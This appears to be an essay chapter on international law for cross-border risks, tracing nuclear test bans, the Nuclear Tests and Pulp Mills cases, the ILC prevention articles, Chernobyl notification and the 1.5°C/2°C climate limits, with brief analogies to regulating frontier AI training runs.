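The Castle Bravo test turned fallout into a political issue. In April 1954 Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to testing. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition against the tests from more than 9,000 scientists. Volunteers in St Louis, Missouri, collected children's milk teeth, in which researchers found rising levels of strontium-90 from fallout.

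The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a test ban. They could not agree on a complete ban because seismologists could mistake a small underground explosion for an earthquake. The Americans and British wanted inspections on Soviet soil, which the Soviet government regarded as a cover for spying. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States soon followed. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought them close to war, both governments wanted an agreement. In July 1963 the negotiators left out underground tests and agreed within two weeks to ban all others.

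The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves the testing state's territory. Like the no-harm principle, this rule depends on what crosses the border, but debris alone breaches it, even if a neighbour can't prove injury. A party may withdraw if extraordinary events endanger its "supreme interests", and amendments require the agreement of all three original parties.

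The 1963 test ban greatly reduced the yearly dose, although France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere. Consent had little to do with how the treaty came about. Three nuclear powers wrote it and then invited other countries to join. Neither the Marshallese nor any other people living downwind took part in the talks.

The testing states also gave up less than a ban on atmospheric tests might suggest, because they had learned to test underground. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963. The ban also made it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons. But self-interest alone does not explain the treaty. The military still had uses for atmospheric tests and would have kept them if protests and measurements of fallout had not made them politically damaging. Underground testing made it easy for governments to respond to this pressure. Voters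 in the testing countries had more influence on the treaty than any right of people elsewhere to refuse the tests.

### Australia and New Zealand against France

In most years from 1966, France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia about 6,000 kilometres east of Australia. On 9 May 1973, Australia and New Zealand each took France to the International Court of Justice.

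The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1973) sets out Australia's unusual argument that fallout on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty and took away its right to decide "whether Australia and its people shall be exposed to radiation from artificial sources". On this view, France did wrong by making a decision that belonged to Australia, so Australia did not have to prove that anyone had fallen ill. Australia also claimed that all states had a right to be free from atmospheric tests, and that France was polluting the high seas and interfering with ships and aircraft there.

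The French government replied that the doses were negligible. It pointed out that Australia's own radiation advisers had found no danger to health in any of their reports from 1967 to 1972. France argued that it had broken no rule because no damage had been proven, and that if Australia believed there was a legal limit on atomic pollution, it should say what the limit was.

That answer is strong against a claim of injury but weak against a claim about consent. However, Australia's principle would also apply to much more than nuclear tests. Reactors and coal-fired power stations release traces of radioactive material that cross borders, and if any trace needs permission, every state has a veto over its neighbours' industry. Australia could have limited its claim to deliberate explosions, or to doses above some level, but then it would have needed the kind of threshold that France was asking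 for.

France refused to take part in the case, arguing that the court had no jurisdiction because France's 1966 acceptance of its jurisdiction excluded disputes over national defence. Australia relied on a separate 1928 treaty for settling disputes, which France had never formally left. On 22 June 1973 the judges decided by eight votes to six that this gave them enough of a basis for an interim order, which protects the parties' rights until judgment. They ordered France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. The judges said only that the evidence did not exclude irreparable damage, without finding that the fallout was harmful. That test is much easier to meet than the one in Trail Smelter.

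France held another series of tests that summer and one more in 1974. Australia detected the fallout and called the tests a deliberate breach of the order, but the court could not enforce it.

During 1974, French leaders announced that testing would move underground. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing said in July that the current atmospheric tests would be the last. Australia's attorney-general thought these statements gave his country no legal protection. The International Court of Justice (1974) disagreed, holding that a state can bind itself by a public promise if it intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts the promise or gives anything in return. Since Australia wanted the atmospheric tests to end and France had promised to end them, the judges found by nine votes to six that the claim "no longer has any object". They ruled the same way in New Zealand's case.

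The court therefore never ruled on whether a state may decide for itself what radiation its people receive. Four dissenting judges objected that Australia had a right to a decision on its claims. Sir Garfield Barwick, the judge Australia had appointed for the case, added that the court had not asked the two sides about the effect of the French statements. He thought France had conceded no right to Australia by promising to stop testing, and had even implied that it had been free to continue.

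The individual opinions come closer to the merits. Judge Federico de Castro reasoned from Trail Smelter that if a state can demand an end to noxious fumes from a neighboring state, it can demand an end to radioactive fallout. But he left open whether an intrusion is unlawful in itself or only when it does damage. The answer determines whether it is unlawful to expose people to a danger that has not yet hurt them. He also thought that Australia could not ask on behalf of the whole world for a ruling against all atmospheric tests.

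Judge André Gros attacked Australia's record on nuclear testing. The country had helped Britain test bombs on Australian soil in the 1950s, and in March 1962 its foreign minister had said that if American security required atmospheric tests, "the United States must be free" to hold them. Gros thought Australia could not call the same conduct unlawful when France did it. The four dissenters replied that the law might have changed as knowledge of fallout grew and the 1963 treaty gained acceptance. That is a fair reply about the law, but Australia's history suggests that it objected partly because the bombs were French. The people of French Polynesia, who lived much closer to the explosions, could not have brought a case themselves.

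### New Zealand's return in 1995

The 1974 judgment allowed New Zealand to return to the court if the judgment's "basis" were affected. In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced eight more tests at the French sites, this time underground, and in August New Zealand asked the court to reopen the case. The International Court of Justice's *Request for an Examination of the Situation in Accordance with Paragraph 63* (1995) records New Zealand's claim that underground explosions had already let some radioactive material into the sea and could release much more. New Zealand relied on the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. It argued that France had to carry out an environmental assessment first and show that the tests would cause no contamination, which would have reversed the burden of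 proof applied in Trail Smelter.

France answered that the earlier case had concerned only atmospheric tests and was closed. Australia and four Pacific island states, including the Marshall Islands, tried to join the case on New Zealand's side. On 22 September the court rejected New Zealand's request by 12 votes to three, as Andrew Kelly reported for Reuters. Jim Bolger, New Zealand's prime minister, called it a decision "on purely technical grounds". The judges had not approved the tests, which France had already resumed.

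France stopped testing in January 1996 after six of the planned eight tests, amid boycotts and protests in many countries, and signed a comprehensive test ban that September. The pressure probably shortened the series, though France also said that it had the data it needed. In 1974, too, France had faced legal and political pressure at a time when it was ready to test underground. Judge Isaac Forster, who voted to end the 1974 case, saw the move underground as "simply a technical step forward". He may have understated the effect of the protests, since a government indifferent to foreign opinion would have had no reason to announce the change to the world. But neither France in 1974 nor the three powers in 1963 accepted that the people exposed to the fallout had a right to refuse it.

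## The Uruguay River pulp mills and the duty to assess, notify and consult

In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to require France to assess the dangers of its nuclear tests before conducting any more. The court dismissed the case without deciding whether France had to do so. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over two pulp mills, the court held that international law requires such an assessment when an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border. But it let one mill keep operating even though Uruguay had approved it without first notifying Argentina.

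### Two permits at Fray Bentos

The River Uruguay forms the border between the two countries. Under a 1975 treaty, a country that plans works liable to affect the river must first inform a joint commission. The commission has 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other country. If it might, or if the commission can't agree, the planning country must send the other the technical details. The other country then has 180 days to respond, and if it objects, the two have another 180 days to negotiate.

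Both mills were planned for sites near the Uruguayan town of Fray Bentos, across the river from the Argentine region of Gualeguaychú. In July 2002 the Spanish company ENCE gave Uruguay's government an environmental impact assessment of its planned mill. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) records that the commission twice asked Uruguay for this assessment and received only a summary written for the public. Uruguay granted ENCE an environmental permit on 9 October 2003 and sent Argentina the full assessment 18 days later. In February 2005 it granted a permit for the second mill, planned by the Finnish company Botnia, without having sent the commission any documents about it. Argentina received those documents between August 2005 and January 2006.

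During those months, a joint group of experts met 12 times but failed to resolve the dispute. Meanwhile, Uruguay let Botnia start building a port, a chimney and the mill's foundations. Argentina went to the court in May 2006, which it could do only because the 1975 treaty sends disputes about the treaty's meaning there. ENCE gave up its site that September. Botnia's mill began production in November 2007. Payne (2010), in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, calls it one of the largest in the world. Protesters from Gualeguaychú blocked the bridge between the two countries for more than three years.

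### A breach that cost Uruguay little

In April 2010 the court found, by 13 votes to one, that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. Uruguay had argued that the commission already knew about the mills from the companies. The judges held that the state had a duty to inform the commission itself, which information from a company could not replace. Uruguay also described the foundations and chimney as preparatory work. The judges counted them as construction, which Uruguay should not have allowed during the talks, because there is little point in negotiating over a mill that is already being built.

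The court found, by 11 votes to three, that Uruguay had not broken its duty to prevent pollution. Argentina argued that the treaty took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay should have to prove the mill harmless. The judges left the burden of proof on Argentina. They saw no clear link between the mill and the dioxin in fish or the deformed microscopic animals that Argentine scientists had reported. Two of the dissenters, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, thought the court should have appointed its own experts instead of sorting through the two governments' rival studies.

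Argentina asked for the mill to be dismantled. It argued that the procedure exists to protect the river, so a country that skips it has also failed to protect the river. This argument has some merit, since nobody can know what changes Argentina might have won if Uruguay had consulted it in time. But the judges treated the duty to follow the procedure and the duty to protect the river as separate. Once the talks had failed, in February 2006, Uruguay was free to build over Argentina's objections, and the mill had done no proven harm since it opened. Dismantling it would therefore have been out of proportion to the breach. Argentina received a declaration that Uruguay had acted wrongfully, but no compensation for its claimed losses in tourism and farming, and no guarantee that Uruguay would follow the procedure next time.

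A declaration of wrongdoing gives a government little reason to wait. In 2006, when the court considered whether to halt construction, it said that building the mill could not create a fait accompli. By 2010 the mill had been running for more than two years, and it stayed open. This is tolerable for a pulp mill, because pollution shows up in water samples and the operator can correct it. Later in 2010 the two countries agreed to monitor the mill jointly. Such a declaration would be worth much less after a disaster that nobody could reverse.

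### Why neighbours may object but not refuse

The idea that a state may go ahead after talks fail comes largely from the Lake Lanoux arbitration of 1957. France planned to divert water to a power station from a lake in the Pyrenees that fed a river flowing into Spain. It promised to return the same amount of water through a tunnel before the river reached Spanish users. Spain argued that their nineteenth-century border treaties required France to get its agreement. The tribunal held that France had to consult Spain in good faith and take its interests into account, but did not need its consent, because requiring consent would let one state block another from exercising authority over its own territory.

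A government with a veto could block a useful project for unrelated reasons, or demand large concessions in return for its agreement. The International Law Commission (2001) relied on this reasoning in its articles on prevention, which also give affected states no veto. The weakness of this rule is that the country that expects the benefits makes the final decision. The Lake Lanoux tribunal insisted that consultations "must not be mere formalities", but it is hard to know whether a government has weighed its neighbour's objections or only listened politely.

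Lake Lanoux is also a poor precedent for extreme dangers. The tribunal noted that Spain had not claimed the works would pollute the water or carry any abnormal risk. It was deciding who controls a river when the downstream country will get all its water back, so it had no reason to consider a project that might kill large numbers of people abroad. Australia's claim over French fallout, which the court never decided, came much closer to addressing that kind of danger.

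### When a state must assess

In the most influential part of the Pulp Mills judgment, the judges found that environmental impact assessment had become so widely accepted that general international law now requires it where a proposed industrial activity may have a significant adverse impact across a border. A state that skips the assessment has not exercised due diligence, even if no treaty mentions one.

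But the court left the content of the assessment to each state's own law. The assessment must suit the size and likely effects of the project. The state must complete it before the project begins and monitor the effects afterwards. Argentina argued that Uruguay also had to consult the people living on both banks. The court found no such duty in the documents Argentina relied on, though it noted that Uruguay had consulted those residents. So a government can often satisfy international law with a study that follows its own rules, even if those rules require little.

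In December 2015, the court refined the test for when this duty applies as it decided two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Costa Rica objected to Nicaragua's dredging of the San Juan River, and Nicaragua objected to a road about 160 kilometres long that Costa Rica had built, much of it beside the same river. The court said that a state must first make a preliminary check of whether its project risks significant cross-border harm. If it does, the state must carry out a full assessment, and if that confirms the risk, it must notify and consult the other country where that is necessary to decide how to prevent the harm. The court added that the duty is not limited to industrial activities.

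The judges decided that Nicaragua's dredging programme carried no risk of significant cross-border harm, so Nicaragua did not have to assess it. Costa Rica's road did carry such a risk, because of its length and its position near the river, and the studies Costa Rica made after starting construction came too late. Nicaragua could not show that soil washing off the road had done significant harm, so, like Argentina in the pulp mills case, it received only a declaration of the breach.

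The preliminary check spares governments from studying every bridge and warehouse near a border, but it also lets the state of origin decide whether the rest of the procedure begins. If a government sees no risk, it does not have to assess the project further or notify anyone. A court can correct that judgment only if it has jurisdiction, and usually only years later.

### The International Law Commission's seven steps

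The 2001 articles go into more detail than either judgment. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. The state of origin requires operators to obtain its permission before they start a hazardous activity or make a major change to one.
2. Before it decides, it makes sure that someone has assessed the harm the activity could do abroad. The operator normally does the work, but the government takes responsibility for the conclusions.
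3. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the government notifies the states likely to be affected and sends them the available technical information behind it.
4. It waits up to six months for their response before deciding on the permit.
5. If any of these states asks for consultations, they agree on a reasonable period for them and look for preventive measures that all of them can accept.
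6. They seek an equitable balance of interests. They weigh the risk, and the chances of preventing or repairing the harm, against the value of the activity to the state of origin. They also consider the cost of prevention, possible alternatives and the standards that the affected state applies at home.
7. While the activity continues, they exchange any information that helps to prevent harm, and they go on doing so afterwards if it leaves a danger behind, as nuclear waste does.

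A state that has received no notice can still start the process by giving documented reasons for believing it is at risk. During the consultations, it can ask the state of origin to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. If a dispute lasts more than six months and the states can't agree on how to settle it, either can demand an impartial fact-finding commission. They must consider the commission's report in good faith but don't have to accept it.

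The procedure applies even to a low probability of disastrous harm because, as the International Law Commission explained, risk depends on the combined effect of the harm's probability and size. Significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious, and the procedure does not cover a very small chance of harm that is only significant. The definition of risk sets no numerical threshold, so governments could reasonably disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance of extinction qualifies.

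The test for whether a risk exists is what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, not how confident the operator is. Governments also have to look for dangerous activities on their territory. How much a government should know was contentious during the drafting. In *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023), Pemmaraju, who led the Commission's later work on the subject, recalls that developing countries resisted a rule presuming that a state knows the risks of every plant on its soil. They had in mind Bhopal, where gas from a plant under American corporate control killed thousands of Indians in 1984. Governments that host AI developers have a similar problem, since the company usually knows much more about its model than the regulator does.

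The Commission limited the articles to "physical consequences" mainly to exclude the effects of monetary and economic policy, and it illustrated the limit with a stockpile of weapons. The articles would cover an accidental explosion, which follows from the nature of what is stored, but not a war, which somebody has to decide to start. By this reasoning, an attack that a person plans with a model's help looks more like the war. A model that damages a power grid after escaping its developer's control looks more like the explosion, although a lawyer could still object that software has no physical quality. Brunnée and Schrijver point out that the articles also leave out harm to the high seas and other areas beyond any state's control.

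### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

Assessment and consultation come before an activity starts, but once something has gone wrong, other countries mainly need a prompt warning. The Soviet Union failed to give one in 1986. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. The Swedes first looked for a leak in their own plant, then traced the material to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government made a brief public announcement that evening, more than two and a half days after the explosion.

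The delay mattered because people can protect themselves from iodine-131 quite easily if they act early. Iodine tablets taken in time keep most of it out of the thyroid, and parents can stop giving children fresh milk. Poland, a Soviet ally, learned of the cloud from its own monitoring stations and began giving iodine to children on 29 April.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, five months after the accident. A state must immediately notify the countries that an accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and safeguards. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, its likely cause and development, the characteristics and expected behaviour of the release, the weather, the monitoring results and the protective measures taken. Notification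 is voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union also signed. It is much easier for a government to promise to notify its neighbours after an accident than to let them comment on a reactor beforehand.

The 2001 articles contain a similar duty for hazardous activities of every kind. The Commission covered compensation separately in 2006, in non-binding principles on allocating loss. Under these, states should make sure that foreign victims receive prompt and adequate compensation. The operator should normally be liable without proof of fault and carry insurance or other financial security, with industry or state funds making up any shortfall. This arrangement could work for a cyberattack that costs a few billion dollars, but no insurer could cover an engineered pandemic.

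### A frontier training run taken through the procedure

Suppose a company plans to train a model with ten times the computing power it used for its last one, and its government decides to follow the 2001 articles in full, whether or not the law obliges it to. The company would need the government's permission before training starts, and again before any major change, such as giving the model control of the company's servers, offering it to the public or publishing its weights.

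The assessment would cover the model's potential for misuse in biological attacks and cyberattacks, the chance of losing control of it, and how well the company protects its weights from theft. Engineers can estimate a pulp mill's discharges from its design, but assessors cannot test a model before it is trained. They would have to extrapolate from smaller models, then test the new one at intervals during training and again before each new use. Many planning laws require only a single study at the start, which would miss most of the important risks.

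If the assessment found a low probability of disaster, the government would have to notify every state likely to be affected before it approved the run. A virus or an escaped system could reach any country, so the government would have to notify all 192 other members of the United Nations. The International Law Commission expected most activities to concern only a few states, but suggested that when many are affected, the information could pass through an international organisation.

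The file would probably contain little detail. The articles let a government withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, as long as it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can. A company would want to keep its training methods secret, and a government that regards AI as a military asset could claim national security for nearly everything else. Some secrecy would also protect the recipients, since sending 192 governments a detailed account of how a model helps with pathogens would be dangerous. Those governments would still be entitled to at least a general description of the risk and the harm they might suffer.

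Then the government would wait for up to six months, long enough for a rival in a country that ignored the procedure to gain a substantial lead. This is the best argument against one country adopting the procedure alone. But the other states have influence only because of the wait, since objections that arrive after training may be too late. The Pulp Mills judgment suggests how governments might try to get round the wait. A company could call the first weeks of computation preparatory, as Uruguay did with the foundations, but it would be wrong for the reasons the court gave against Uruguay.

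Consultation would be the hardest step. One working day of talks with each of the 192 governments would take almost nine months, so they would have to negotiate in groups. The factors they are supposed to balance would not help much. One is the chance of repairing the harm, which is hard to weigh when the harm is human extinction. Another is the standard that affected countries apply at home, but most countries have no frontier developers and therefore no such standard. The few that do have frontier developers would have little basis for objecting to a risk they allow their own companies to take.

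If the talks failed, the state of origin could approve the run even if all 192 governments objected. Giving each of them a veto would also be unworkable, since a single government could then stop a model that the rest of the world wanted. The articles include no middle option, such as a vote. Consultation without a veto is a reasonable compromise between two neighbours, because each will sooner or later want to build something that the other dislikes. That reason is much weaker when a handful of countries do all the building.

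Emergency notification would be the easiest part to apply to AI, because it doesn't require predicting what a model will be able to do or agreeing on whether the risk was worth taking. If someone stole a model's weights, or the model copied itself to machines outside the company, the government would have to notify other states without delay. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports would be far too long. The need for a warning may also be greater than it was in 1986. Swedish technicians detected radiation from Chernobyl with instruments at their own power station, but governments have no comparable instrument for detecting that a model has been stolen or has escaped in another country.

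## How states agreed on climate limits of 2°C and 1.5°C

The International Law Commission's procedure deals with one hazardous project at a time and sets no overall level of risk for the world. Governments set such a level for climate change. In 2010 they agreed to keep warming below 2°C above the pre-industrial average, and in 2015 they promised to try for 1.5°C. Few of them thought 2°C was harmless, so they were negotiating how much danger the world should accept. The countries in most danger took part in the talks.

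### Where 2°C came from

The 2°C figure goes back to a 1975 paper by William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale. Climatechange.ie's *How did we end up with a 2C climate limit?* says he "thinks out loud" in it about a reasonable limit on carbon dioxide. He reasoned that the global climate had varied by about 5°C between distinct regimes and was already near the warm end, so another 2 or 3°C would take it outside anything observed in several hundred thousand years. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* quotes Carlo and Julia Jaeger, who have studied the target's history, calling this "perhaps the first suggestion" of 2°C as a limit for policy. With this argument, Nordhaus showed that such a climate would be unfamiliar, but not how much damage it would do.

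In 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which climate talks still take place. It aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but names no temperature, as Climática's *1.5 and 2°C* points out. In 1995 an advisory council to the German government tried to define what was dangerous. It took the highest global average temperature in climate records of recent geological history, about 16.1°C, and added half a degree, which was a judgement about how much people and ecosystems could stand. That allowed 1.3°C more warming, which would bring the total to roughly 2°C above the pre-industrial level.

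The European Union's environment ministers adopted a 2°C limit in June 1996 and said that carbon dioxide should stay below 550 parts per million, nearly double the pre-industrial concentration of 280. The best estimate at the time was that a doubling would eventually warm the world by 2.5°C, so a concentration of 550 would probably have led to more than 2°C of warming.

The Hong Kong Observatory's *What is the "2°C Target"?* traces the ministers' figure to impact studies by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. Such studies can estimate how harm grows with temperature, but they show no point at which warming stops being safe. Whoever sets a limit has to decide how much loss is acceptable and how much to spend on avoiding it. Pielke, in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, asks why the limit should not be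 1°C or 3°C, and he is right that the science alone did not determine the figure. But almost 200 governments needed a number to measure themselves against, and any other number would have been open to the same objection.

At the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled most of the final text among themselves. Their accord recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, although politicians had chosen that limit. Tuvalu, Bolivia and several other countries objected, so the conference took note of the accord without adopting it. A year later, in Cancún, the conference adopted the 2°C limit. Bolivia objected again because it thought the text allowed too much warming. The Mexican chair, Patricia Espinosa, ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto.

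### The small island states' campaign

The Alliance of Small Island States, a negotiating group founded in 1990, thought a 2°C limit suited other countries but was too risky for its own members. Many people in those states live on atolls only a few metres above the sea, behind coral reefs that warm water kills. By 2009 the alliance was demanding a limit below 1.5°C, under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive", and more than 100 countries supported it. The islands emitted too little to gain leverage by offering cuts. Those in the Pacific produce about 0.03% of the world's greenhouse gases, according to a comment in Science Media Centre's *UN Environment Programme*. But climate conferences decide by consensus, and overruling several dozen governments is much harder than overruling Bolivia was.

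At Cancún, states agreed to a formal review of whether 2°C was strict enough. Between 2013 and 2015, more than 70 experts answered negotiators' questions in meetings called the structured expert dialogue. Its final report rejected the idea that warming is safe up to 2°C. It called the limit a "defence line" that governments should defend stringently, and said less warming would be better. The report said the science on 1.5°C was less robust, but after its publication governments could no longer present 2°C as a limit set by science.

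At the Paris summit in December 2015, the Marshall Islands' foreign minister, Tony de Brum, assembled a coalition of rich and poor countries behind a stronger deal. He had seen the flash of the Castle Bravo nuclear test when he was nine. Article 2 of the Paris Agreement includes the 1.5°C limit the islands wanted, but in weaker terms than the 2°C limit. It commits its parties to holding warming "well below 2°C" and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C.

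In return, island states conceded mainly on liability. They had long wanted the talks to deal with loss and damage, meaning harm that neither emission cuts nor adaptation can prevent. Article 8 recognises loss and damage, but the United States would not accept anything that might support a claim for compensation. Governments therefore stated in the decision adopting the agreement that Article 8 does not "provide a basis for any liability or compensation". They did not agree on a fund for loss and damage until 2022. Contributions to it are voluntary, and by 2025 governments had pledged less than $1 billion.

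The US government also opposed binding emission targets, which would have needed the Senate's approval. Hours before adoption, its lawyers noticed that the text said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets. The organisers changed this to "should" and presented the change as a correction of a typing error.

### What half a degree is worth

The Paris conference wrote the 1.5°C figure into the agreement before it asked the IPCC to study that level of warming. The IPCC's report, *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, appeared in October 2018 and compared the harm at 1.5°C and 2°C.

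| Effect | At 1.5°C | At 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Decline of warm-water coral reefs | 70–90% | more than 99% |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | about one a century | at least one a decade |
| People facing severe heatwaves at least every five years | about 14% | about 37% |
| Insect species losing over half their range | 6% | 18% |
| Sea-level rise by 2100 | 0.26–0.77 m | about 0.1 m more |

These figures justify the islands' campaign, but they also show how much danger remains under the stricter limit. Most coral reefs die at 1.5°C too. According to IISD's *ICJ sets legal benchmark for climate action* (2025), the International Court of Justice later noted that even 1.5°C of warming is not considered safe.

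### From a temperature to a pledge

To know what a temperature limit requires of them, governments need it converted into tonnes of emissions. Warming from carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the total amount people have ever emitted, and each trillion tonnes adds about 0.45°C. To calculate the remaining carbon budget, scientists subtract the warming so far from the limit, allow for other gases such as methane, and divide what is left by that rate. In September 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) put the budget for 1.5°C at 130 billion tonnes from the start of the year, according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, so the budget would last a little over three years.

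The size of the carbon budget also depends on how large a chance of exceeding the limit people accept. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit 500 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020 onwards for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, but only 300 billion for an 83% chance. A risk tolerance has to specify both a limit and an acceptable probability of exceeding it, but governments agreed only on the temperature, and Article 2 gives no probability.

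States have also not agreed on how to divide the carbon budget. Equal shares per person would favour India, while shares in proportion to present emissions would favour the United States. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for 37 developed and former communist states and the European Union without using a general formula. On average, they had to cut emissions to 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. The United States never ratified the protocol, Canada withdrew from it, and it has no targets for the years after 2020.

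Under the Paris Agreement, each government must prepare its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and submit a new one every five years. The agreement does not require governments to achieve their pledges. The committee that oversees compliance must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

Governments' pledges have never been enough to meet the limit. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports UNEP's October 2026 finding that the best remaining path to 1.5°C requires global emissions to fall by 18% between 2025 and 2030 and by 45% by 2035. The pledges, if every government kept them, would cut emissions by 5–8% and 11–15% by those dates. Warming would reach 2.6°C by 2100 if governments kept their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Of the 1.3°C by which current policies would exceed 1.5°C,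 about 0.2°C comes from governments not keeping their pledges and 1.1°C from pledges that were too small.

Climate Action Tracker, a group of researchers who rate governments' climate plans, reaches similar results. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects warming of 2.7°C under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. If they also kept every long-term promise, including those to reach net zero emissions, warming would be 1.9°C. The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement added less than 0.1°C to the projections.

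### Passing the limit

The year 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the pre-industrial average, but the 1.5°C limit refers to long-term warming. Climate Action Tracker puts long-term warming at 1.3°C in 2024 and expects it to pass 1.5°C around 2030. In May 2026 the UN Secretary-General still described the goal as within reach, according to UN Geneva's *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026). Less than four months later, UNEP said for the first time that staying below 1.5°C was impossible. Its director wrote in a foreword, quoted in Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon*, that the goal "must now be approached from above".

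Approaching 1.5°C from above means letting the temperature pass that limit and then bringing it back down, which climate scientists call overshoot. On the best path UNEP considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. People would have to remove some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, about eight years of present emissions. UNEP is unsure that this is possible, according to its summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Ice sheets and coral reefs may not recover from the warmest decades even if the average temperature returns to 1.5°C.

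### The court's opinion of July 2025

The Paris summit had tried to close the question of responsibility, but it was reopened at the International Court of Justice. In 2019 a class of law students in the Pacific began campaigning for an advisory opinion from the court, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). Vanuatu took up their idea, and in 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the court what international law requires of states on climate change. The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025.

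Article 2 of the Paris Agreement puts 2°C first, but the International Court of Justice (2025) held that 1.5°C is now the primary goal. The court relied on decisions from the 2021 and 2023 climate conferences, where the parties resolved to pursue 1.5°C. Under the law of treaties, such later agreements guide the interpretation of the original text, so governments had tightened the limit without amending the treaty.

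The court found that each state's pledge must reflect its "highest possible ambition" and that all the pledges together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. It rejected some governments' argument that they could put whatever they liked in their pledges. Since no government writes all the pledges, one with a weak pledge can always blame the others for a shortfall. The court listed factors that should affect a state's effort, including its past emissions and level of development, but it gave no formula, and the carbon budget has still not been divided among states.

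The court applied a due diligence standard, as in the pulp mills case, but called it "stringent" because the threat is so serious. A government has to pass adequate laws, enforce them against private companies and look for the scientific information it needs. It breaches its duty if it uses scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore plausible signs of danger. It should also assess the climate effects of especially large projects before they start. Much of this rests on the customary no-harm principle, which binds the United States even though it has left the Paris Agreement.

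#### Harm from many sources

The Trail Smelter tribunal dealt with one smelter, but greenhouse gases from every country mix in the air, so nobody can trace a flood in Vanuatu to a particular power station. The International Court of Justice addressed this problem by separating responsibility from compensation.

A state is responsible if it has failed to take proper care, for example by granting licences to explore for oil or by leaving companies' emissions unregulated. Because the wrong is that failure, not the emissions themselves, judges can examine one state's conduct before anyone has proved that it caused any damage. An injured state may also bring a claim against one responsible state without suing the others. The court pointed out that scientists can calculate each state's total contribution to global emissions.

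To receive compensation, an injured state must prove "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its loss. Some governments had argued that no state could prove this for climate change, and others had argued that courts should presume it. The judges rejected both positions and divided the proof into two steps. The first is whether climate change contributed to an event such as a heatwave or flood, which science can often show. The second is how much of the damage a particular state caused, which must be shown with evidence in each case.

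Suppose a cyclone does $1 billion of damage to an island, scientists attribute 30% of that to climate change, and the state being sued has produced 5% of past emissions. On a simple proportional approach, which the court did not prescribe, that state would owe at most $15 million, and less if only some of its emissions resulted from a breach of duty. A poor country could bring a claim this way, but it would have to pay for a lot of scientific work to recover a small part of its loss.

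The judges also held that states owe these duties to all other states, since everyone shares the climate. A country could therefore complain of a breach even if it had suffered no damage itself. This was a considerable change from the 1974 nuclear tests case, in which Judge de Castro had rejected claims on behalf of the whole world.

The court found that the 2015 liability clause did not displace the general rules on state responsibility. The judges cited declarations that several states had made when they joined the climate treaties, saying that those rules still applied. The islands had given up less in Paris than the US negotiators probably thought. But the court's opinion does not order anyone to pay, and a state that wants compensation still needs a court with jurisdiction.

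#### The General Assembly's vote

On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly endorsed the opinion in a non-binding resolution, by 141 votes to eight with 28 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* (2026) lists the eight as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States are the three largest oil producers. The US government had reportedly pressed other countries to oppose the resolution and Vanuatu to withdraw it, according to Inside Climate News' *U.N. General Assembly Embraces Court Opinion*. Vanuatu went ahead, but the sponsors had toned down the text under pressure from major emitters, as AFP reported in BSS's *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026).

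By then the legal limit was nearly out of date. Cornerstone Barristers' *Bigger than we thought it was going to be* had already raised the question of whether a duty to meet 1.5°C makes sense when the world is passing it. The duty can still apply as one to return to 1.5°C, which is how UNEP now reads the Paris goal, but this gives weaker protection to an island that has to live through the decades above that limit.

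### Did the limits change anything?

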